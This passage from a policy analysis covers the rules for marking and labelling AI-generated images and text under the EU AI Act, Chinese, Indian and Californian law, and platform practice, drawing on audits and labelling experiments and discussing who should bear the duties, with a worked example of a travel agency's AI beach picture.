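The developer would find it difficult to meet that duty with weights alone. A signature in the decoder, like the one Fernandez and colleagues built, could point to a web page naming the developer and the model. But the act also requires the time and date a picture was made, which the signature cannot record because the same 48 bits appear in every picture. The developer could supply the time and date through separate marking code, but that is the code the fine-tuner deleted. The developer would have to argue that nothing better was technically feasible.

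The free verification tool poses a similar problem for models released only as weights. SB 1000 lets a small provider send users to someone else's tool instead of building its own, a change that Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists among the bill's main revisions. But the link has to be easy to find in the system's user interface, and weights released on their own have no user interface.

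The AI Act does not prohibit the fine-tuner from removing the marking code, and Apache 2.0 permits it. Even if the developer had signed the code of practice, a sentence in the documentation would have satisfied the code. The app company must add its own marks. If it did not, California's penalties of $5,000 a day would exceed its maximum EU fine of €60,000 in about two weeks.

In California, if the developer learns of the deleted code, it can send the fine-tuner a notice and a copy to the host. The fine-tuner then has to restore the marking or withdraw the model, and the host can no longer plausibly deny knowing about the deletion. The app company can keep running its downloaded copy only if it adds the disclosures itself. Someone who uses the model privately at home is unlikely to receive a notice.

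## Labelling duties on deployers and distribution platforms

Even after the app company has marked the beach picture, the EU's AI Act requires the travel agency, as the deployer, to tell viewers that it is artificial. The social network that shows the picture to thousands of people has no duty under the Act, so what it does depends on other laws and its own policies.

### What deployers have to label

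Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. They got no extra time to comply, unlike providers of existing systems.

In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the AI Act's definition of "deepfake" broadly. The definition requires a resemblance to "existing" people, objects, places or events, but the Commission considers it enough that the thing shown could plausibly exist. A travel agency that advertises with an AI-generated picture of an invented beach would therefore have to label it, whether or not the agency meant to deceive anyone. Pictures that nobody could take for real, such as an elephant driving a car, need no label.

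Several of the Commission's examples come from advertising. An advert may show a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape without a label, provided it does not mislead people about the car. An AI image that makes a product look better than it is needs a label. An agency that uses AI to depict a hotel's beach must also label the picture, because the beach is part of what the hotel is selling.

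People must be able to see or hear the label without any tool, so a travel agency that makes pictures with an AI app cannot rely on the app company's watermark. The duty falls on whoever decides whether and how to use the AI system. If the agency had hired an advertising firm and let it choose the tools, only the advertising firm would be a deployer. A client that takes no interest in how its pictures are made is therefore less likely to have a labelling duty than one that gets involved.

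The duty for text is narrower. It covers a newspaper website's AI summary of a council decision or a weather service's AI-generated storm warning, but not novels, most product descriptions or a chatbot's answer that only the person asking can see. Text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it.

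This exception makes sense if the aim is to make someone responsible for mistakes. It does little for readers who want to know whether a machine wrote an article, because a newspaper can publish entirely AI-written articles without a label as long as an editor checks them. It may also be hard to enforce. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories outside the media need a policy for reviewing text but do not have to document each review, so an authority investigating a suspicious article might find no record of whether anyone had read it.

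Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works fall under a lighter rule. The deployer still has to disclose them, but can do so where the notice does not spoil the work, such as in a film's opening credits or on an exhibition leaflet. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary rule applies. A video of a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product does not qualify for the lighter rule if it only shows what the product does.

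The Act also exempts purely personal, non-professional use. Under the final guidelines, this includes deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, although posting one publicly is arguably no longer purely personal. The guidelines changed on this point from the draft of May 2026. An activity counts as professional if it brings in money regularly, so an influencer who earns a living from videos has to label a deepfake, while a hobbyist with just as many followers does not. Laws on matters such as defamation still apply to both.

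The exemption could cover a large share of the deepfakes on social networks. The platform may be the only party able to label them.

### The EU icon

The code provides a free EU icon built around the capital letters "AI". One version adds "GENERATED", another adds "MODIFIED", and a basic version leaves room for the deployer's own explanation. In user tests in several member states, people found icons clearer when they included a word of explanation. Signatories can use an equivalent label instead. Viewers must be able to recognise the label without clicking. In a video, it should appear at the start and, where possible, again at regular intervals, so that people who join late or see only a clip still notice it. An audio deepfake normally starts with a short spoken notice.

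### Four sets of rules for platforms

According to the European Commission, a service that only spreads other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission's guidelines "strongly" encourage such services to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but do not require them to. A platform takes on duties under the AI Act if it supplies its own generator, as X does with Grok, or uses AI to make its own advertising.

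The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public health. Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure: labelling realistic fakes prominently and giving users an easy way to label them too. The labelling measure covers fakes made with any technology, including ordinary editing software. But a platform may choose other measures if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks are more specific, but they too only recommend measures, such as keeping labels on content when users reshare it.

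China gives platforms much less choice. Under its labelling measures, a platform has to check the metadata of what users upload, and the notice it shows depends on what it finds:

1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
2. If the metadata contains no such mark but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
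3. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects AI generation.

The platform adds its own record to the file's metadata, which the next service can read. Users have to declare AI content when they post it, and private accounts are not exempt as they are in the EU. Labelling a picture as "suspected" AI content, rather than stating that it is AI content, is fairer to a photographer whose genuine picture sets off a detector, though many viewers may not notice the difference.

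India relies mainly on users' declarations. Social networks with more than 5 million registered users must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content. A network that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The rules cover realistic audio and visual content depicting people or events.

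California's AB 853 focuses on provenance data that is already in the file. From 2027, large platforms will have to check for such data in a widely adopted format, tell users when it reliably shows that content came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, platforms also may not knowingly strip it.

| Rule | Who must act | On what signal | What they must do | From |
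|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No platform that only spreads others' content | None | Nothing; preserving marks and labels is encouraged | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly EU users | None specified | Reduce systemic risks; labelling is one option | 25 August 2023 for the first platforms |
| China's labelling measures | Services that distribute online content | Metadata, the user's declaration or detected traces | Show a notice matching the evidence and add to the metadata | 1 September 2025 |
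| India's amended IT rules | Social networks with over 5 million registered users | The user's declaration, checked by technical measures | Label synthetic content | 20 February 2026 |
| California's AB 853 | Social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with over 2 million monthly users | Provenance data in a widely adopted format | Disclose the data, let users inspect it and keep it | 1 January 2027 |

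Suppose the travel agency uploads a screenshot of the beach picture, which carries no metadata, and doesn't disclose that the picture is AI-generated. In California, the network would have no provenance data to disclose. A Chinese network could still label the picture as suspected AI content if its detector found traces of AI generation. In India, the rules might not apply, because an empty beach is arguably neither a person nor an event. If they did apply, the network would have to ask the agency whether the picture was AI-generated and check the answer. In the EU, a single misleading hotel advert is unlikely to amount to a systemic risk, and only the agency would be breaking the labelling rule.

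### How often platforms label marked content

Several audits have tested the easiest case, in which someone uploads a fresh file from a well-known AI tool with its marks intact. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on 516 AI-generated posts it had published on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. For its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

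In the newest study, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X on 21 September, and the eight videos among them to YouTube as well. Free tools could find machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17 files. A day after the uploads, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 posts, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
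|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two audits used different tools and files, and a single upload changes YouTube's September rate by more than 12 percentage points. Even so, the increase at Instagram is too large to be explained by chance alone. The marking duty took effect for new systems between the two audits, but many of the tools were older, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed.

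Platforms miss many marks because they do not read every format. Meta's image generator writes its mark in a metadata field from the standards body IPTC. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some of these images in March, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By September, TikTok recognised the Meta image in a newer test, but X did not.

Two Chinese tools in that test, Kling AI and HappyHorse, marked their files in the format that China prescribes. The platforms labelled only 4 of the 11 uploads from these tools, compared with 32 of the other 48. A company can therefore comply with one country's marking rules while platforms elsewhere ignore its marks.

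Platforms also continue to remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves an AI-generated video from one network and posts it on another, the second network often has fewer signals to detect than the first had.

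### Deepfakes that real users post

To find out how well labelling works outside such tests, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms in late August 2026. They searched for words related to public risks, such as "war", "flood" or "migrants", and for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Three researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand, using the Commission's definition of a deepfake.

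The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of these, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as artificial only if they could see clear signs. They saw none in five posts that a platform had labelled as AI, which suggests that they missed some of the most convincing fakes.

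The lower rate is not surprising, because people who want to deceive can remove marks or use tools that do not add them. Platforms' own rules also leave gaps. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 40 platforms' policies from spring 2025 and found that only 18 provided for labels on AI content. In August 2026, X still did not require users to label AI content, and Instagram's requirement left out images. In *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that on 2 December Instagram announced tougher enforcement and put more responsibility on creators to label both images and videos.

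A label is also of little use if it is hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the larger sample appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. On YouTube the figure was 18%, while TikTok and X showed all their labels directly.

In May 2026 YouTube introduced its own detection system, which can label videos that carry no provenance data. Creators can remove a label added by this system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This protects people whose genuine videos are flagged by mistake, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

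Advertisers seem to disclose even less than ordinary users. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a study by Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection. The company ran its own detector on Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine files, about 340 of these would be false alarms, which would still leave some 3,000 AI files and at most two disclosures. Many of these adverts may not legally need a label, since the EU rule exempts harmless backgrounds and obviously unreal scenes. But the study classed 70% of the AI media as made to look real.

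Nobody can currently use the EU's public database of moderation decisions to work out how much AI content a platform labels. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) counted 153 million entries for "synthetic media" up to April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in about 130 million of them, reducing its visibility in 19 million and labelling it in 1.4 million, or 0.9%. These figures do not show that platforms rarely use labels, because the entries cover only the decisions that platforms choose to file under that heading. Platforms may also have acted on some of this content for reasons other than it being synthetic.

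### What labels do to belief

An AI label describes how a picture was made, but people often mistake it for a judgement on whether the claim next to the picture is true.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI labels affect belief in news posts. Its 1,354 participants rated posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, which is what lawmakers want. But people also became more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. A real photograph of an old flood, presented as today's news, could therefore become more convincing because other posts in the feed carry AI labels.

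Labels on text have a similar effect. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article, which suggests that a label explaining what the AI did would cause less unwarranted distrust. The EU's separate icons for generated and modified content provide some of this information.

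A message can influence people even when they believe a label saying that AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed AI-written arguments about public policies to 1,601 Americans. They told some that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The arguments shifted people's views by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the labels did not significantly change this, although more than nine in ten participants believed them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from 3,861 people who read a news article about a proposed policy. The label lowered their trust in the article's accuracy and their interest in the policy, but did not measurably change their support for it.

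These experiments used arguments and news text, which people can judge on their merits whoever wrote them, whereas a video's value as evidence depends on whether the event it shows happened. But Clark and Lewandowsky found in 2026 that a deepfake video of a confession influenced people's view of the person's guilt even when they had been warned that it was fake.

Platforms label only some AI content, so the effect on everything else matters a great deal. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes the concern that people may take a missing label as a sign that content is authentic or true. The clearest measurements come from older research on fact-checking. In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, 1,568 people decided which news stories they would consider sharing:

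| | False stories people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No warnings on any story | 30% |
| Stories with a "false" warning | 16% |
| Unmarked false stories, when others had warnings | 36% |

The warnings worked well on the stories that carried them, but made the remaining false stories more attractive. Whether people end up sharing fewer false stories overall depends on how many of these get a warning. If *c* is the share with a warning, the average sharing rate in per cent is

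16*c* + 36(1 − *c*)

This equals the original 30% when *c* is 0.3, so if fewer than about three in ten false stories carried a warning, people would share more false stories than if none did.

That threshold is close to the 33% of deepfakes that carried a label in the risk-related searches. The comparison is rough, because an AI label is weaker than a "false" warning and the added trust in unmarked stories probably shrinks when warnings are rare. Still, it suggests that labelling a small share of deepfakes could do more harm than good, and that platforms gain more from finding more deepfakes than from enlarging existing labels.

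Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy. When they marked some true stories as verified, people were willing to share only 27% of the unmarked false ones, because they no longer took a missing mark as approval. Camera data could have a similar effect on social networks, and California's rule will require large platforms to disclose both camera data and AI marks.

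## The dispute over who should carry the duties

The AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output and deployers to label deepfakes. A developer that supplies only a model has no such duty, and neither does a social network that only spreads other people's content. Some critics want to extend the duties to model developers, because they are few and control the design. Others want to extend them to platforms, because they are the last to handle content before people see it. Many of the businesses that already have duties want lighter ones.

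Under any proposal, the duty should ideally fall on whoever can do the work at the lowest cost, and an authority must be able to find and fine them. It also matters how much AI content the duty covers and who has to pay for deception they had no part in.

### Model developers

In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) stand by their earlier proposal that developers should supply a working detector before release.

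The model's developer can usually make text output detectable most easily, because adding a text watermark requires access to inference, the stage at which the model generates its answer. An app company that sends questions to another firm's model and receives finished text has no such access. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which the software association signed with three other technology associations on 3 July, says that this lack of access affects the industry broadly. Images are easier, because the app company can watermark the finished picture.

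The four associations conclude that providers need flexibility until text watermarks mature. But if only the developer can add the mark, the law could instead require the developer to add it or to give its customers the access they need to add it themselves. The associations may be asking for flexibility because they represent model developers as well as companies that build on their models, so a new duty on developers would fall on some of their own members.

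Authorities can easily find large developers, and Knott and colleagues would focus enforcement on large providers that do too little to support detection. They also expected a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules elsewhere because they use the same generators everywhere. Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text worldwide fits that prediction.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because users can remove or weaken the marks. Knott and colleagues therefore propose a ban on publishing the weights of new "frontier" models, meaning the best-performing models from the best-resourced companies. They also argue that people can use open models to practise evading other companies' detectors. This ban would not affect the small image generator in the beach example or any weights already in circulation. A wider ban would cover new small generators, but it would also deprive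 independent detector builders of the open models they use to produce training examples.

A duty on every developer would also burden volunteers who publish models for free and so have no sales revenue to pay for testing a watermark. Knott and colleagues suggest that governments could bear some of the costs, especially for smaller companies. A subsidy would help with the expense, but fine-tuning could still remove the watermark.

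The drafters of the EU's code on marking at first wanted model suppliers to mark output, then made this voluntary. The second draft took account of written feedback from hundreds of participants and observers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The Commission said the new version gave signatories more flexibility and reduced the burden of compliance, according to a 2026 notice of the same title from CEPIC, the picture agencies' association.

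The change eased obligations for model suppliers but left the marking work to downstream providers such as the app company, many of them much smaller. A model supplier can still voluntarily sign the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that its marks and detectors meet the requirements, so its customers have less to test themselves.

### System providers and deployers

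*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) proposes placing more of the duties further down the chain, on deployers and professional users. The paper's terms differ from the AI Act's. In the paper, a deployer adapts a model for a particular purpose, as the app company does, and a professional user generates output for work, as the travel agency does.

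Hacker and colleagues describe a "regulatory dilemma". Developers would have to control uses they cannot foresee if the law bound only them, but binding only users would burden people who cannot inspect or change the model. The paper therefore proposes regulating the uses while requiring companies along the supply chain to cooperate, so that those nearer the use can get what they need from the developer. It also supports a role for watermarks built into the model. Hacker and colleagues are wary of heavy general duties on developers, which open-source projects and small companies would find hardest to meet.

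The beach picture shows the advantage of placing the duty on those who know how the content is used. The travel agency knows that the picture stands in for a real beach, and it can write "AI-generated" underneath with almost no effort. The code encourages app companies to make this even easier by offering a button that adds a visible label. Under the draft guidelines, deployers could also meet their duty by using the labelling tools of large platforms, according to Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*.

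Duties are much harder to enforce on businesses that publish AI-generated content than on model developers. An authority can identify the leading developers, but millions of European businesses could publish an AI-generated picture, and a business that omits the label looks much like one that published a photograph. The authority would need a complaint, a surviving mark or a forensic detector to know which businesses to investigate.

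Hacker and colleagues exempt private users, as the AI Act largely does, although private users post many of the deepfakes on social networks. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) argues that harmful use is difficult to regulate without giving users some responsibility. A defender of the exemption could reply that no authority can supervise everyone who posts a picture, and that trying would intrude on many harmless jokes and birthday cards.

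The think tank Interface proposed a narrower limit in its *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026). It asked the Commission to confirm that criminal and harmful conduct involving non-consensual sexual deepfakes never counts as purely personal, even in a private chat where nobody earns money. This would bring such conduct under the labelling rules without requiring every hobbyist to label pictures. But a label does little for the person depicted, and Interface stresses that labelling such content does not make it legal.

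Businesses that have to label content complained mainly that the Commission's draft guidelines covered too much of it. On 17 June 2026 the EBU (2026), which represents Europe's public broadcasters, joined private broadcasters and advertising sales houses in warning the Commission by letter that the broad definition of a deepfake would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. A day later, the retailers' association EuroCommerce wrote in its letter *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026) that it supported transparency about deceptive content, such as impersonation and fraud, but also considered the scope too broad.

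The technology associations wanted the definition to cover only people, objects, places and events that exist. The travel agency would still have had to label its picture of the hotel's beach, because the beach exists. But a realistic picture of an invented flood in an unnamed town might have needed no label, though it could alarm people just as much. The Commission kept the broader reading in its final guidelines.

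BSA and the other associations also argue, without citing a study, that blanket labels overload people with information, so that they get used to the labels and stop paying attention. The broadcasters' worry has better support, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels made people more hesitant to believe true claims too. A broadcaster could therefore lose some trust by labelling an AI reconstruction of a real event.

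The associations' complaint about timing was weaker. They objected to the Commission encouraging deployers to apply marks before the providers' December deadline, because providers might not yet have built the necessary tools. That was reasonable for machine-readable marks, but a travel agency can add a visible caption without its supplier's help. The objection mostly stopped applying on 2 December, when the providers' extra time ran out.

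### Media, social networks and search engines

Once reliable detectors exist, Knott and colleagues expect schools and many employers to use them without being told to, because these institutions need to know who did the work. They are less sure about companies that spread content to the public, and they propose different rules depending on each company's incentives.

| Company | Incentive to check for AI content | What Knott and colleagues propose |
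|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and broadcasters | Strong, because they depend on their reputation | Check everything they publish and flag AI content, even after human review |
| Social networks | Weak, because US law holds users responsible for posts | A legal duty to check all posts and flag AI content; less reach for accounts that mass-produce it for advertising money |
| Search engines | Fairly strong, but Google has little competition | Flag AI-generated sites or rank them lower; leave out sites with large amounts of undisclosed AI content |

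They would also let social media users opt out of all AI content, and require networks to report how much of it they find. These reports would fill a gap in the EU's moderation database.

A duty on platforms has the widest coverage. It can apply to a private user's deepfake, a picture from a foreign app and the output of an open-weight model after someone has switched off its marking. The largest platforms are few and easy to identify, and they already run automated classifiers on what users post. The duty would still not cover content that people send by email or post on small websites.

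A detector's mistakes can harm people who had nothing to do with AI. For example, a photographer whose genuine picture gets an AI label may lose readers or work. Knott and colleagues accept this and would make avoiding false positives the main priority, with checks that errors do not affect some demographic groups more than others. They also recommend flagging a single user's AI content rather than removing it, which makes a mistake less harmful.

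Moderation can also restrict free expression. Knott and colleagues reply that someone who posts a text written entirely by AI has spread it without expressing it, so the right to free expression may apply differently. This is only partly convincing, because a person who posts an AI-generated cartoon of a minister expresses an opinion by choosing and posting it. Knott and colleagues allow for degrees of human involvement, but a detector that examines only the finished picture cannot measure that involvement.

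Viewers might take a missing flag as proof that a person made the content. Knott and colleagues suggest a general notice telling viewers when detection is unreliable. Forensic detection is still unreliable, so a platform might have to show this notice permanently for now. Until forensic detection improves, a platform's duty would mainly be to read marks, and its success would depend on companies further up the supply chain adding them.

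EU law gives those companies little assurance that platforms will preserve their marks. The code only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to keep metadata on AI content. Google and Meta have signed that part of the code, but this does not oblige YouTube or Instagram to stop stripping metadata.

### Sharing the duties

Knott and colleagues support duties on both generators and the rest of the chain. They want separate provenance legislation that would require cameras, editing programs, broadcasters and networks to record and preserve information about where content came from. They would give special attention to programs that paraphrase text or alter images, because people can use them to escape detection. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* likewise calls for regulation that considers developers, deployers and end users together.

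Shared duties make it easier for each company to blame another. If the beach picture reaches a viewer without a label, the app company can say its watermark was present, the network that it had no decoder, and the agency that it relied on both. The remedy is to make each responsible for a separate task. The code does this for system providers, who may use someone else's mark but are responsible for the result. The technology associations want a similarly strict order between providers and deployers.

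Sharing the duties also requires more companies, including small ones, to pay for compliance. The code lets small companies comply in simpler ways, and a shared detector could reduce their costs further.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the stages depend on each other. All the starting figures here are invented. Suppose 90% of AI content comes from systems that mark it, 70% of the marks survive until upload, and platforms read 50% of the surviving marks and show a label. Then

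labelled share = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 31.5%

People who want to deceive others may prefer tools that don't mark their output. If only 40% of deceptive content comes from marking systems and the other rates stay the same, platforms label 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 14% of it. The table shows what happens if a law raises one of the rates by ten percentage points.

| Improvement | All AI content labelled | Deceptive AI content labelled |
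|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 14.0% |
| More content comes from marking systems | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| More marks survive | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| Platforms read more marks | 37.8% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.0% | 24.0% |

Raising the rate at one stage by ten percentage points raises the overall rate by a tenth of the product of the other two rates, so the gain is largest at the stage with the lowest rate. For AI content as a whole, that stage is the platform, which reads only half of the marks it receives. For deceptive content, it is the generator, because 60% of that content was never marked.

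The best place for a new duty depends on what lawmakers want to achieve. Making platforms read marks would do most to help people recognise ordinary AI content. If lawmakers are mainly worried about deception, the most useful change would be for more of the deceivers' tools to mark their output. That is also the hardest change to bring about, because those tools probably include open-weight models with the marks switched off and services that ignore the law.

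A duty at only one stage can also raise labelling only so far. Even if platforms read every surviving mark, they would label 63% of all AI content and 28% of deceptive AI content. If every system marked its output and nothing else changed, platforms would label 35%. Improving all three stages together adds 16.5 points to the overall share, more than the 14.3-point sum of the separate gains, because each extra mark is then more likely to survive and be read.

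Measured rates could replace some of the invented ones. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, 52 of the 59 uploads carried machine-readable signals, and the platforms labelled 34 of those 52, or 65%. That is higher than the invented 50%, but the researchers used fresh files from well-known tools, which are easier to recognise than the average upload.

Platforms can also label content without reading a mark, for example by relying on what the uploader declares, but the formula leaves this out. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 audit of TikTok accounts run by AI agents, in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%.

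Forensic detection could add more. Suppose a platform's detector catches 30% of the deceptive content that marks fail to reveal. The labelled share would rise from 14% to

0.14 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 39.8%

This is well above the 24% from improving all three stages. But such a detector would also flag some genuine photographs, and the formula does not account for this.

### Costs and users who switch tools

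The calculation treats every ten-point improvement as equally expensive, but the costs probably differ, so coverage figures alone cannot settle the dispute over cost. In the example, getting platforms to read more marks adds 6.3 points to the share of all AI content that is labelled, and getting more systems to mark adds 3.5. The platform improvement is therefore better value only if it costs less than 1.8 times as much as the marking improvement. For deceptive content, the platform improvement adds 2.8 points and the marking improvement adds 3.5, so the platform improvement would have to cost less than 0.8 times as much.

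People may also change tools when marks become harder to remove. Knott and colleagues mention a press report about a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported reliable detection and a rival did not. Suppose better watermarks raise survival from 70% to 80%, but enough users leave to reduce the share of content from marking systems from 90% to 80%. Platforms would then label

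0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32%

A better watermark barely improves detection if people switch to models without one. A duty on all providers reduces this problem, but people can still switch to open-weight models they run themselves, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

The formula also gives the same weight to a fake that nobody sees and one that a million people see, so the percentages understate the case for a platform duty. A network knows which posts are spreading and could check those first, using slower detectors or human reviewers that would be too expensive to use on every upload. The developer, the app company and the travel agency cannot do this, because they do not know in advance how many people will see the picture.
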